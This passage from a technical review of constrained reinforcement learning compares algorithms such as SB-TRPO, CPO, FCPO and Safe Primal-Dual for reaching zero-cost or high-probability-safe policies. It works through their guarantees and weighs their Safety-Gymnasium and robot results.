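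A zero limit removes some of CSPO's theoretical support, because its analysis assumes that some policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit, which is impossible when $d = 0$. The multiplier still can't fall, and the optional schedule for $\alpha$, which divides the excess by the limit, sets $\alpha$ to its maximum of 1 for almost any positive cost. Belouadah and colleagues also warn that the scaling works less well when costs are sparse and gradient estimates are noisy. If the true gradient is near zero, as for the robot trapped on a large patch, dividing by its squared length mostly amplifies noise.

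### Combining a penalty with a trust region

*Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps CPO's trust region but replaces its cost constraint with a penalty like P3O's, weighted by $\sigma$. Every policy in the trust region is then an allowed solution, so the paper's algorithm, FCPO, needs no separate recovery step.

The penalty has a kink at the limit, which makes it awkward to optimise directly. FCPO introduces a slack variable $\xi$, which should equal the predicted margin below the limit, and repeats three steps on each batch of data:

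1. It updates the policy to raise reward while bringing the predicted margin close to $\xi$.
2. It adjusts $\xi$, balancing the penalty for a negative margin against the remaining mismatch.
3. It changes a multiplier in proportion to that mismatch.

The multiplier can therefore respond several times per batch, instead of once.

Sun and colleagues prove that, from any starting policy and with a large enough $\sigma$, the constraint violation never increases. Once the policy is feasible, it stays feasible and its reward never falls. However, the guarantee allows an unsafe policy's violation to stop falling before it reaches zero. It applies to an idealised update with a pessimistic allowance for prediction errors. The practical algorithm drops this allowance because it would make the steps very small.

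In tests on eight tasks with a limit of 25, FCPO met the limit on six and earned the most reward on all eight. On the swimming task it earned 147, compared with 39 for CPO. P3O did poorly in this comparison, earning less than 1 on both goal tasks and reaching a cost of 286 on the humanoid task. (The results for CPO and P3O on one of the circle tasks are identical to the last digit, which suggests a copying error.)

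The two failures were the goal tasks, with costs of 29.8 for the point robot and 31.4 for the car. Raising $\sigma$ from 5 to 40 didn't bring either below 27. Sun and colleagues present the small effect of $\sigma$ as a strength, which it is on the other tasks. On the goal tasks, it suggests that the penalty was already large enough and that something else, such as errors in the predicted cost, kept the policy over the limit. Individual episodes varied widely even on tasks where the average cost was within the limit. The point robot's circle task had an average cost of 13.7 with a standard deviation of 23.

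### Starting with a loose limit

All of these methods push an unsafe policy towards the final cost limit from the first update. *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2024) instead starts with a loose limit and lowers it during training. It calls this a cost-limit curriculum and, like Wagner and colleagues, assumes violations during training do no harm.

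A grid example illustrates the benefit of lowering the cost limit gradually during training. The agent has to cross five river tiles to reach its goal and may enter at most five. CPO and a PPO-based multiplier method both fail when trained with this limit throughout, and the agent stays where it started. With a gradually falling limit, both find the direct route.

Three of the schedules are fixed in advance. A fourth, dynamic schedule keeps the current limit until the average reward and cost have each changed by less than 10% between two successive windows of episodes. If the agent meets the limit at that point, the algorithm sets the next one slightly below the agent's recent average cost. If the agent doesn't, the algorithm adds noise to the policy to encourage exploration.

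Shperberg and colleagues tested the schedules on three difficult Safety Gym tasks with a car robot. The limit was loose for up to 95% of the 10 million steps and strict for the rest. The table shows how much the schedules improved return over a constant strict limit, as a range across the tasks. The second column shows the limit halfway through a schedule that falls from 100 to 25.

| Schedule | Limit halfway | Gain with the multiplier method | Gain with CPO |
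| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | 53 | 10–300% | 3–30% |
| Linear | 63 | 20–600% | 5–60% |
| Cosine | 78 | 20–400% | 10–40% |
| Dynamic | varies | 40–900% | 15–80% |

The final costs were similar with and without a curriculum, and in both cases the multiplier method met the strict limit while CPO exceeded it. The largest percentages probably reflect very low returns under the constant limit. Using a curriculum led to more violations during training, with the fewest under the exponential schedule and the most under the cosine schedule.

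### When a gradual limit helps

A limit that tightens gradually should help most when a limit that is strict from the start would teach the agent to avoid the task. In the corridor, a limit of 0.5 allows the robot to enter in every run even if it drives onto the patch half the time, so it gets practice inside. As the limit falls, the robot can comply by entering less often or by driving better, but only driving better preserves its reward.

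Starting with a loose cost limit and tightening it during training can do harm when the best behaviour under the loose limit leads away from the best safe behaviour. In a second river grid, the agent may enter only one river tile, but a dry path leads around the water. An agent trained with the strict limit from the start finds this path. With all three fixed schedules, the agent learns to cross the river and still does so when the limit becomes strict. With the dynamic schedule, the agent finds the dry path, presumably because the schedule's added noise helps it abandon the crossing.

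A limit that falls too fast only postpones the problem. In the example with an initial cost of 10, lowering the limit from 10 to 1 in steps of 1 per update still drives $\lambda$ to 6.0, and the cost first rises to 13.7. Steps of 0.1 reduce the first peak of $\lambda$ to 4.2. A loose limit has the same weakness if it is still far below the starting policy's cost.

If the final limit is zero, the multiplier can still fall during the earlier stages, but not during the last, when little cost should remain. If the training run in the example enters the last stage with a cost of 0.5 and $\lambda = 2$, the multiplier ends at 2.2, compared with 6.5 when the limit is zero from the start.

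## Requiring a fixed share of the possible cost reduction at each update

Penalty methods have to weight cost relative to reward, and when the cost limit is zero, a multiplier used as this weight can only increase. SB-TRPO (safety-biased trust region policy optimisation), an algorithm by Wagner and colleagues, doesn't need such a weight. It requires each update to achieve a fixed share of the largest cost reduction that the trust region allows, and uses the remaining freedom to raise reward.

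### The ideal update

Let $c_k^*$ be the lowest expected cost of any policy in the trust region around the current policy $\pi_k$. The largest possible reduction is then $J_c(\pi_k) - c_k^*$, and the next policy solves

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le J_c(\pi_k) - \beta\,\big(J_c(\pi_k) - c_k^*\big), \qquad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k \,\|\, \pi) \le \delta.$$

The *safety bias* $\beta$ is greater than 0 and at most 1. Suppose the current cost is 10 and the lowest-cost policy within reach has a cost of 6, so the largest possible reduction is 4. With $\beta = 0.75$, the cost has to fall by at least 3, so the update picks the highest-reward policy within reach whose cost is at most 7.

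The lowest-cost policy that an update can reach always meets the requirement, so the update always has a solution and SB-TRPO needs no recovery step. Under a loose cost limit of 7, a policy can stay at 7, but SB-TRPO requires a further reduction at each update for as long as the cost can fall.

Setting $\beta = 1$ gives CPO with a cost limit of zero. The requirement is then $J_c(\pi) \le c_k^*$. If the trust region contains a policy with zero cost, $c_k^*$ is zero and the update is CPO's normal one. Otherwise, only the lowest-cost policies in the trust region qualify, as in CPO's recovery step, except that the update now chooses the one with the highest reward if there are several.

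A smaller $\beta$ allows an update to raise the robot's chance of entering the corridor, which CPO could never do. Say the robot enters with probability 0.5 and, once inside, drives onto the patch with probability 0.01. Let $\delta = 0.01$, with the divergence summed over the robot's two decisions. A recovery step cuts the expected cost by about 95% and makes entering slightly less likely. With $\beta = 0.75$, the cost has to fall by only 71%. The best update lowers the chance of driving onto the patch once inside to 0.0026 and uses the rest of the trust region to raise the chance of entering to 0.56.

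### Why the cost and the reward converge

Wagner and colleagues prove that the ideal update converges from any starting policy in any problem with finitely many states and actions. Let $J_c^*$ be the lowest expected cost of any policy, which is zero if a perfectly safe policy exists. Then $J_c(\pi_k)$ tends to $J_c^*$ for every $\beta$ in $(0, 1]$. If $\beta$ is below 1, $J_r(\pi_k)$ also tends to the highest reward available at that cost.

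The proof reuses the coin-toss argument, in which one policy mixes two others and its cost and reward are weighted averages of theirs.

The cost never rises, because the trust region contains the current policy, so the cost converges to some value $L$. Suppose $L$ is above $J_c^*$. Then infinitely many of the policies lie close to some policy with cost $L$. Mixing a small share $\alpha$ of a minimum-cost policy into that policy lowers the cost by $\alpha(L - J_c^*)$, and for small enough $\alpha$ the mixture lies inside the trust region. Each update near that policy must therefore lower the cost by at least roughly $\beta$ times this amount. The amount does not shrink over time, so the cost would eventually fall below $L$, which is a contradiction.

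For the reward, suppose the policies keep returning to a level below the best. They then pass close to some policy $\bar\pi$ that has the lowest possible cost but can still gain reward. Mix $\bar\pi$ with the best of the cheapest policies to get a policy $\pi'$ that is inside the trust region, has cost $J_c^*$ and earns more than $\bar\pi$. Now consider the candidate

$$(1-\beta)\,\pi_k + \beta\,\pi'.$$

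The candidate's cost is $(1-\beta)J_c(\pi_k) + \beta J_c^*$. Rearranged, the update's requirement is a cost of at most $(1-\beta)J_c(\pi_k) + \beta c_k^*$. The candidate meets this requirement because $c_k^*$ is at least $J_c^*$. The next policy has the highest reward among the policies that meet it, so its reward is at least as high as the candidate's, and the reward can't keep returning to the lower level.

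The condition $\beta < 1$ matters at this step. With $\beta = 1$, the candidate is $\pi'$ itself. In the corridor, $\pi'$ never drives onto the patch, while $\pi_k$ still does so with some small probability. The KL divergence from $\pi_k$ to a policy that never takes one of $\pi_k$'s actions is infinite, so no finite limit on the divergence allows an update to $\pi'$, however close the two policies are. With $\beta < 1$, the candidate keeps a share of $\pi_k$, and the divergence stays finite.

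### What the theorem takes for granted

An exact update uses the true cost and reward of every policy in the trust region, including policies whose actions the robot has never tried. Suppose the first policy never enters the corridor. Its cost is already zero, and the trust region does not restrict how the robot drives in a place it never visits. With $\delta = 0.01$, the exact update would produce a policy that enters the corridor in about 1% of runs and steers around the patch every time. A real algorithm would have no data from inside the corridor and no basis for choosing a policy that enters it.

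A neural network may also be unable to represent a mixture of two of its own policies, because its weights affect many states at once. Training can then stop at a local optimum that the proof rules out.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence either, so it doesn't bound the cost after 1,000 updates. Where no policy is perfectly safe, convergence to the lowest expected cost can still mean frequent safety violations. If the strip and the ledge were the only two routes, SB-TRPO would converge to the strip, which has the lower expected cost but violates safety in every run.

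### Mixing a reward step with a cost step

The practical algorithm uses the same linear approximation as CPO, with gradients $g_r$ and $g_c$ and the matrix $F$ for the KL divergence. It computes two full-length steps. The reward step $\Delta_r$ raises predicted reward as much as the trust region allows and ignores cost, as in ordinary TRPO. The cost step $\Delta_c$ lowers predicted cost as much as possible and is the same as CPO's recovery step. The required reduction is $\epsilon = -\beta\, g_c^\top \Delta_c$, and the update is a weighted average,

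$$\Delta = (1-\mu)\,\Delta_r + \mu\,\Delta_c, \qquad \mu = \frac{g_c^\top \Delta_r + \epsilon}{g_c^\top \Delta_r - g_c^\top \Delta_c}.$$

This $\mu$ is the smallest weight on the cost step that achieves the required reduction. If the reward step alone achieves it, $\mu$ is zero. Both steps satisfy the quadratic KL limit, and so does every weighted average of them, because the region within that limit is convex.

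For example, suppose the cost step changes the predicted cost by $-2$, the reward step changes it by $+1$, and $\beta = 0.7$. The required reduction is 1.4, so

$$\mu = \frac{1 + 1.4}{1 + 2} = 0.8.$$

The mixed step changes the predicted cost by $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times (-2) = -1.4$, exactly as required.

A line search then shrinks the step until, on the sampled data, the measured KL divergence is within the limit and the estimated cost has fallen. This protects against errors in the approximation but not in the samples.

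For this version, Wagner and colleagues prove only a local result. A small enough step along $\Delta$ lowers the cost if the cost gradient is non-zero. A small enough step also does not lower the reward if $\beta < 1$, the reward gradient is non-zero, and the cost step does not lower predicted reward.

### When the mixed step lowers reward

The second guarantee does not cover the example just given. Both steps have full length, and the cost step changes the cost by $-2$ while the reward step changes it by $+1$. The cosine of the angle between them is therefore $-0.5$, which makes the angle 120 degrees, using the trust region's KL-based measure of length. The cost step therefore lowers the reward by half as much as the reward step raises it. If the reward step raises the reward by 10, the mixed step changes it by $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 5 = -2$.

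In general, let $\varphi$ be the angle between the two steps. Unless the reward step already cuts the cost enough, the mixed step's predicted change in reward is

$$1 + \cos\varphi - \beta$$

times the gain of the reward step alone. At right angles this is $1 - \beta$, or 25% with $\beta = 0.75$. It becomes negative once the angle exceeds about 104 degrees.

This is partly due to the averaging. The average of two full-length steps in different directions is shorter than either, so it leaves part of the trust region unused. The exact solution of the linearised problem uses all of it. In the example, the exact step would achieve the same cost reduction and raise the reward by about 2.7 instead of lowering it by 2. Wagner and colleagues derive a formula for the exact step but don't use it, because they consider it numerically fragile when $F$ is large or badly conditioned. Averaging would save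 little computation, if any, because both steps need the same two natural gradients.

The difference matters in the corridor. In the table, the robot enters with probability 0.5 and $\beta = 0.75$. The last two columns show the predicted change in reward as a share of what the reward step alone would gain.

| Chance of driving onto the patch | Angle between the steps | Mixed step | Exact step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
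| 0.5 | 125° | −33% | +11% |
| 0.1 | 103° | +2% | +47% |
| 0.01 | 94° | +18% | +61% |

Under the practical algorithm, a robot that drives badly therefore starts by avoiding the corridor, much as it does under CPO. But as its driving improves, the angle between the two steps gets closer to a right angle, and from a chance of about 0.1 the updates make entering more likely again. SB-TRPO can recover from early avoidance here if the robot still enters often enough to collect data inside.

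### Behaviour close to zero cost

SB-TRPO with $\beta = 1$ is equivalent to CPO for the ideal updates, but the linearised versions differ once the cost is low, because the linearly predicted reduction can exceed the cost itself. In the 100-step example with 0.5 expected violations, the largest predicted reduction is about 1.0. CPO only requires the predicted cost to reach zero, which takes half of that reduction. SB-TRPO with $\beta = 0.75$ requires three quarters of it, and so leaves less room for improving reward at this point. Below about 1.1 expected violations, CPO always requires the smaller reduction.

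When a batch contains no violations, SB-TRPO's estimated cost gradient is zero, so $\mu$ is zero and the algorithm takes a full reward step. The update doesn't measure how close the policy is to violating safety. On a task in which a car drives in circles between two boundaries, Wagner and colleagues found that policies that had reached almost zero cost sometimes became unsafe again for a while, which they attribute to the lack of such a measure. The barrier in C-TRPO provides one, but it has no effect when the limit is zero.

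### The tests with a limit of zero

Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with 11 other algorithms on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Six are navigation tasks for the point robot or the car at the most difficult level, which has the most hazards. The other two have speed limits, one for a hopping robot and one for a swimming robot. Each algorithm trained for 20 million steps with each of five random seeds. The other algorithms all had a cost limit of zero, and SB-TRPO used $\beta = 0.75$ on every task.

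Average cost and average reward can hide what matters under a hard constraint, so they also report the safety probability and a measure they call *safe reward*. With $R_i$ and $C_i$ for the total reward and total cost of episode $i$, it is

$$\text{safe reward} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N R_i\,\mathbb{1}[C_i = 0].$$

Safe reward counts an episode with any violation as zero, whatever reward it earned. It therefore equals the safety probability multiplied by the average reward of the episodes without violations.

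Safe reward is only informative alongside the safety probability, because it counts episodes with violations as zero. A policy that often violates the constraints can still score well if its few safe episodes earn a lot. If a policy's rewards are negative, violations raise its score by replacing a negative number with zero.

The table gives both measures for the point robot driving to goals and the car driving in circles. FOCOPS first solves nearly the same update as CPO without requiring the solution to be a neural network, then finds a network close to that solution.

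| Algorithm | Point Goal: safe reward | Point Goal: safety probability | Car Circle: safe reward | Car Circle: safety probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB-TRPO | 1.6 | 0.68 | 7.5 | 0.99 |
| CPO | −1.3 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| C-TRPO | −2.2 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| C3PO | −0.04 | 0.86 | 5.1 | 0.99 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 1.3 | 0.47 | 7.5 | 0.86 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.09 | 0.79 | 11 | 0.81 |
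| PPO with PID control | −1.8 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| FOCOPS | 2.2 | 0.34 | 8.1 | 0.96 |

### Car Circle

This is the navigation task on which SB-TRPO did best. Its policies were safe in 99% of episodes, with an average cost of 0.28. CPO was equally safe but earned about an eighth of the reward. In videos, the policies that CPO and C-TRPO learned mostly drive back and forth near the centre of the circle. This keeps them far from the boundaries but earns little reward, since reward is highest on the outer edge and rises with speed.

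Most of CPO's updates on this task were at 90 degrees or more to the reward gradient, which fits this picture. An SB-TRPO update can also exceed 90 degrees, but with $\beta = 0.75$ this happens only if the angle between the reward and cost steps is more than about 104 degrees. Some updates raised the cost, but Wagner and colleagues report that later ones usually corrected this quickly while reward kept rising.

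The multiplier methods earned at least as much reward as SB-TRPO, but with more violations. TRPO with a multiplier had a safe reward of 11 and a safety probability of 0.81. The standard deviation of that probability across the five seeds was 0.26, so some training runs must have ended with far safer policies than others. For SB-TRPO it was 0.01.

### Point Goal

The goal task is harder, and every algorithm did worse on it. SB-TRPO violated safety in about a third of episodes. CPO and C-TRPO did so in 14% and 12%, but their total rewards were negative. In this task the robot earns reward for moving towards the goal and loses it for moving away, so a negative total means it tended to end up further from its goals.

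The hazards and vases in this task don't move, so a robot that stayed where it started would presumably commit no violations and earn zero reward. CPO, C-TRPO, C3PO and PPO with PID control all do worse than that on both measures, so their higher safety probabilities are not a strong reason to prefer them here.

SB-TRPO does earn some reward, but its policy is unsafe in one episode out of three, so a designer who wants the constraint strictly met would still prefer the parked robot. FOCOPS had a higher safe reward, 2.2, but was safe in only 34% of its episodes.

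SB-TRPO's average cost on this task was 18 per episode, and its average cost on each of the eight tasks was below the usual benchmark limit of 25. *CRAX*, for example, counts an algorithm as safe whenever its cost is below 25, so SB-TRPO would count as safe on every task. TRPO with a multiplier had almost the same average cost on Point Goal, 17, but its safety probability was 11 percentage points higher.

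### The other six tasks

On the two tasks in which a robot pushes a box to a goal, SB-TRPO had the highest safe reward, with safety probabilities of 0.79 for the point robot and 0.71 for the car. P3O came close on both tasks. With the car, it had a safe reward of 0.29 and a safety probability of 0.76, compared with 0.38 and 0.71 for SB-TRPO. Five seeds are too few to separate results this similar. When the cost limit is zero, P3O amounts to a fixed penalty on cost, so a well-chosen penalty may work about as well as SB-TRPO on these tasks.

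Pressing buttons among moving obstacles was the hardest task. SB-TRPO's policy was safe in only 47% of episodes. FOCOPS was the only algorithm with a higher safe reward, but it was safe in just 15%. In the videos, SB-TRPO's robot slowly circles the button area and waits for a way past the obstacles, while most of the other algorithms' robots move away from the area. Results for driving the car to goals were similar to those for the point robot, with a safety probability of 0.66.

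SB-TRPO had no clear advantage on the hopping robot, where CPO and FOCOPS matched its safety probability of 1.0 (to two digits) and earned slightly more. On the swimming robot, C3PO and P3O earned more safe reward than SB-TRPO (78 and 94, compared with 48) but were somewhat less safe. The safety probabilities reported for P3O on the hopping robot and for PCPO, a variant of CPO that projects its updates, on the swimming robot can't be right, because each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

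On seven of the eight tasks, no competing algorithm matched SB-TRPO when both measures are taken together. The paper claims "high levels of safety" in its list of contributions. That description is fair for Car Circle and the two speed-limit tasks but too favourable for the other five.

### The choice of β

Wagner and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ between 0.6 and 0.9. Larger values reduced both cost and reward along a roughly straight line, and most competing algorithms fell on the worse side of that line. Such a trade-off is plausible because the mixed step's predicted changes in reward and cost are both linear in $\beta$. When the reward and cost steps are at right angles, the mixed step keeps 40% of the possible reward gain with $\beta = 0.6$ and 10% with $\beta = 0.9$.

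The required share, 0.75, was chosen using some of the tasks later used to compare the algorithms. This favours SB-TRPO a little, but the possible advantage is limited because the same share was used for tasks as different as box-pushing and swimming.

A positive cost limit is harder to reuse across tasks. According to Wagner and colleagues, learning makes progress only if the policy is allowed a cost of around 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, around 10 when the point robot pushes a box, and well below 1 on the circle and speed-limit tasks. The limit of 15 in their rerun of the competing algorithms was therefore very loose for the easy tasks and slightly tight for the hardest ones. This may be why reward rose only modestly even on the hard tasks. It also means that the rerun didn't give each algorithm its best positive limit.

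### How far the comparison can be trusted

Most of the competing algorithms were designed for positive limits, and a limit of zero disables important parts of some of them. Milosevic and colleagues also designed C-TRPO to satisfy the constraint throughout training, which a comparison of final policies doesn't measure. The tests show that these methods often work poorly when a designer sets the limit to zero without changing the other settings, but they don't show that the methods are poor at the problem they were designed for.

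The other settings were mostly the defaults of a public library. Besides having a different update rule, SB-TRPO used 50 iterations instead of CPO's 15 to compute each natural gradient, less damping, and up to 100 reductions of the step size in the line search instead of 15. It also estimated its gradients without a learned critic. Any of these differences could affect the results, and giving CPO the same settings would have isolated the effect of $\beta$.

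The comparison omits two relevant competitors, CRPO and RESPO. The absence of CRPO matters because it can also solve the corridor problem, with a much simpler rule.

Results from other groups don't fill these gaps, because positive limits are still the norm. *Stochastic Decision Horizons* is a recent case. In its Safety-Gymnasium experiments, *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes CPO and C-TRPO, and the limit in its published settings is 25. *SGPC* (2026), on a method that learns from stored experience, also tests tighter limits of 15 and 5, but even a limit of 5 allows a violation in every episode. The ranking of algorithms may well depend on the limit. PPO with a multiplier was the safest baseline in *CRAX*, where it was the only one to meet every cost bound on the two harder levels. With a limit of zero on Point Goal, it was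 safe in fewer than half of its episodes. (The tasks differ too, so the limit is only one possible reason.)

### The remaining violations

Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to sparse costs and noisy gradients, and the training curves support noise as a cause. With the swimming robot, some updates failed to reduce the cost, although a small enough step with an exact gradient always would. With the hopping robot, reward rose quickly and then declined slowly as the cost continued to fall, as one would expect from an update that prioritises reducing cost over increasing reward.

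Part of the shortfall is due to limited training time. On the task with buttons and moving obstacles, Wagner and colleagues continued training to about 45 million steps, and both reward and cost were still improving at the end, whereas the competing algorithms had levelled off. Using more samples per update would also reduce the noise, but would require a similar increase in computation.

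## Moving from low cost to a high safety probability

If cost reduction works, some episodes eventually contain no violations. The gradient of the safety probability then becomes usable, so training can directly increase the probability that an episode is safe from start to finish.

### Three expected violations

Suppose we want 5% of episodes in the 100-step example to be safe, which is ten in a batch of 200. Each step must then be safe with probability $0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.97$, up from 0.90, and the expected number of violations must fall from 10 to about 3. With exact gradients, three of CPO's recovery steps are enough, raising the probability that an episode is safe from 0.003% to about 16%.

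The last two columns of the table show how many episodes it takes to estimate each gradient with a standard error of a tenth of its size, without a baseline or a critic.

| Chance $q$ that a step is safe | Expected violations | Safety probability | Derivative of the safety probability | Episodes for its gradient | Episodes for the cost gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.003% | 0.003 | 3.8 million | 520 |
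| 0.97 | 3 | 4.8% | 4.9 | 2,000 | 280 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% | 37 | 170 | 280 |

At $q = 0.97$ the safety-probability gradient is usable, but it still needs seven times as many episodes as the cost gradient. It needs fewer episodes than the cost gradient once about a quarter of episodes are safe.

Switching gains little in this example because both gradients raise $q$. It matters more when the two measures rank the options differently, as with the strip and the ledge, where the ledge is better only on safety probability.

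### The Safe Primal-Dual algorithm

Once safe episodes occur, a designer could use the Safe Primal-Dual algorithm by Chen and colleagues, which maximises reward while requiring a safety probability of at least $1-\delta$. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for one episode.
2. Estimate the reward gradient and the safety-probability gradient from that episode, and add $\lambda$ times the second to the first. Either of their two safety estimators will do.
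3. Move the policy's weights along this sum.
4. Check whether an episode of the new policy is safe ($G = 1$) or unsafe ($G = 0$), and update the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big\{0,\; \lambda - \eta\,\big(G - (1-\delta)\big)\big\}.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.002$, the multiplier rises by 0.0019 after an unsafe episode and falls by 0.0001 after a safe one. It stays level when 19 of every 20 episodes are safe, which is the 95% target.

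The theory covers an idealised version. In step 3, this version keeps updating the policy until its combined objective is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible value for the current $\lambda$. Chen and colleagues then prove two results about the long-run average over all the policies that training produces. The average safety probability is at least $1-\delta$, and the average expected reward is at least

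$$R_{\text{prob}} - \frac{\eta(1-\delta)^2}{2} - \epsilon,$$

where $R_{\text{prob}}$ is the best expected reward of any policy that meets the safety target. With the settings above, the middle term is only 0.0009, so the loss depends mainly on $\epsilon$.

The safety result holds because the multiplier accumulates past shortfalls. If average safety stayed below the target, $\lambda$ would grow without limit. The proof rules this out by assuming that some policy exceeds the target by a fixed margin. It also assumes that $\delta$ is below one half.

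A hard constraint ($\delta = 0$) breaks the first of these assumptions because no policy has a safety probability above 1. The multiplier could also never fall, as with a cost limit of zero. Even when $\delta$ is positive, the guarantee applies to an average, so training that alternates between policies with safety probabilities of 0.90 and 1.00 would meet a 95% target.

The theorem's most important assumption is that step 3 maximises its objective almost exactly. Gradient steps cannot find this maximum when every episode is unsafe. The practical version takes a single gradient step per round, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to it.

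### Navigation with a probability constraint

Chen and colleagues tested the practical version on a map ten units wide with five obstacles. The agent had 20 steps to reach a goal, and its reward was minus the squared distance to the goal. They trained the agent five times with each estimator, for 250,000 episodes each time, with a 95% safety target. Average safety over training approached 95% with both estimators, and the average reward per step settled at about −2.

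The multiplier settled near 20 with SPG-REINFORCE and near 10 with SPG-Actor-Critic. Both estimators should lead to the same value if the critic is exact, so the difference may come from bias in this task's critic, which uses only distance.

We can also work out how safe the training was. A multiplier that ends at 20 implies that the share of safe training episodes was at least

$$0.95 - \frac{20}{0.002 \times 250{,}000} = 0.91.$$

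Safe episodes were therefore plentiful for most of training, so the experiment is better evidence about what happens after a switch than about how to reach one.

One experiment compared the safety probability with a cumulative constraint by training policies with many different weights on safety, each held fixed during training. One set of policies received a bonus for each safe step, and the other maximised reward plus a multiple of the safety probability. The trained policies were then run for 500 episodes from random safe positions. At the same level of safety, the policies trained on the safety probability generally achieved higher returns.

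The result was similar on a second map, with one round obstacle of radius 2, 100 steps per episode and a much simpler policy. This is better evidence for using the safety probability than the lunar-lander comparison, because it doesn't depend on how strictly the experimenters set a cumulative limit. The difference is probably because a bonus for each safe step rewards the agent for crossing an obstacle faster, even though crossing it at any speed makes the episode unsafe.

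The results on Safety Gym's Point Goal task are less clear. SPG-Actor-Critic had a return of 6.8 and was safe in 94% of episodes, compared with 5.6 and 89% for a cumulative constraint. The standard deviations were about 6 for return and up to 14 percentage points for safety, so ten training runs do not reliably show which method is better.

### Robots trained on cumulative cost throughout

Mestres and colleagues trained their humanoid and drone policies on a smoothed cumulative cost throughout, but measured the share of episodes with at least one violation. Their results therefore help show whether training needs to switch from cumulative cost to safety probability.

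Their algorithm starts from PPO's step for reward. Let $e$ be the amount by which the expected discounted cost exceeds its allowance, and let $\nabla e$ be its gradient. The algorithm changes the weights by $h\xi$, where $h$ is the step size and the direction $\xi$ has to satisfy

$$\alpha e + \nabla e^\top \xi + \frac{\beta}{2}\|\xi\|^2 \le 0.$$

If PPO's step satisfies this condition, the algorithm takes it. Otherwise, it takes the closest direction that does. When the policy is infeasible, each update must remove at least a share $\alpha h$ of the current excess, according to the linear prediction. SB-TRPO instead requires a share of the largest achievable reduction. If the cost gradient is too small for any direction to satisfy the condition, the algorithm steps against that gradient alone, much as CPO does in recovery.

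For an unsafe starting policy, Mestres and colleagues prove that after $t$ updates the excess is, with high probability, at most $(1-\alpha h)^t$ times its initial value, plus a term for bias and sampling noise. How useful this bound is depends on $\alpha h$. For the drone, $\alpha h = 0.015$, so the first term halves about every 46 updates. For the humanoid, $\alpha h = 0.00001$, so the first term falls by only 6% over the roughly 6,000 updates of the squatting task. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments also break some of the theorem's conditions, so the evidence for the humanoid is almost entirely experimental.

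In simulation, a Unitree G1 humanoid learned to walk while keeping its base at least 0.67 metres high, limiting its tilt and keeping its centre of pressure between its feet. It had far fewer unsafe episodes than with plain PPO, and earned similar reward by the end of training. It also learned to crawl with its head and base below a height limit that tightened from 0.3 to 0.2 metres during training.

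They compared more methods on squatting, where the base had to stay above 0.4 metres. Their algorithm was safer than CPO and earned more reward. It was also safer than PPO with a multiplier, at similar reward. PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well when the penalty weight was right, but the right weight varied considerably between tasks.

The simulated drone, a small Crazyflie, had to fly to a target that moved every five seconds. Some obstacles moved at random and others flew towards the drone. Its violation rate stayed low throughout training, and its return was close to that of PPO with safety penalties. Larger penalties made PPO's training unstable.

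The policies then ran on real robots without further training. The drone avoided two approaching obstacles and stayed inside its arena. Mestres and colleagues do not give violation rates for these runs, so they show that the policies transfer but not how often they are safe. In the simulations, a constraint on cumulative cost was enough to make violations much rarer, which weakens the case for switching to a constraint on the probability of safety.

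### Imitating safe trajectories

Another way to use the first safe episodes is to imitate them. *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2023) proposes SIM, an algorithm that classifies whole trajectories. A trajectory is good if its total cost is within the limit and its reward is above a threshold. It is bad if its cost exceeds the limit or its reward is more than one standard deviation below the current average, and some trajectories are neither.

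In each round, SIM adds new trajectories to its collections of good and bad ones. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the states and actions in bad trajectories from those in good trajectories and in the current policy's runs. The classifier's output replaces the reward in a PPO update, which moves the policy away from bad behaviour. (The published formula has the wrong sign and would reward bad behaviour, but this is presumably only a misprint.)

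The paper's theory describes an ideal policy that never produces bad trajectories and keeps the relative probabilities of the others. If the starting policy $\pi_0$ is infeasible and we call every trajectory over the cost limit bad, each remaining trajectory has probability

$$P_{\pi^*}(\tau) = \frac{P_{\pi_0}(\tau)}{1 - P_{\pi_0}(\text{bad})}.$$

If 5% of trajectories are within the cost limit, conditioning on staying within it makes each of those trajectories 20 times as likely. If the environment is random, there may be no policy that produces these probabilities, since a robot, for example, can't control how its wheels slip.

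If every trajectory is bad, the formula divides by zero, and the practical algorithm has no useful signal either. In the first round, the bad trajectories are the same ones the current policy produced, so the classifier can't tell the two sets apart and rates every action the same. In later rounds, it can distinguish new behaviour from old, and SIM favours anything the robot hasn't done before. But SIM treats a run with 12 violations as just as bad as a run with 40, so nothing steers the policy towards lower cost.

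According to the abstract, SIM works from any starting policy. The conclusion adds the caveat that it "will not work" if feasible trajectories are hard to generate, for example because the constraint is strict. A cost limit of zero is the strictest possible constraint.

Hoang and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by first training a policy using PPO with a multiplier and a cost limit of 28, then applying SIM with a limit of 18. On six Safety-Gymnasium tasks, SIM earned the most reward of the methods that met the limit. Shortening the first phase from 30 million steps to 10 or 20 million lowered the reward, but SIM still beat PPO with a multiplier. A version that learned only from bad trajectories did clearly worse, which also suggests that SIM needs some good ones.

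### Deciding when to switch

None of the algorithms described so far minimises expected cost first and then switches to the safety probability. The case for doing so is inferred from how the two gradients behave. SIM's experiments come closest, because they start with a method that controls average cost and then use labels for whole trajectories. But a trajectory in those experiments could have a cost of up to 18 and still count as good, so they did not aim for runs without violations.

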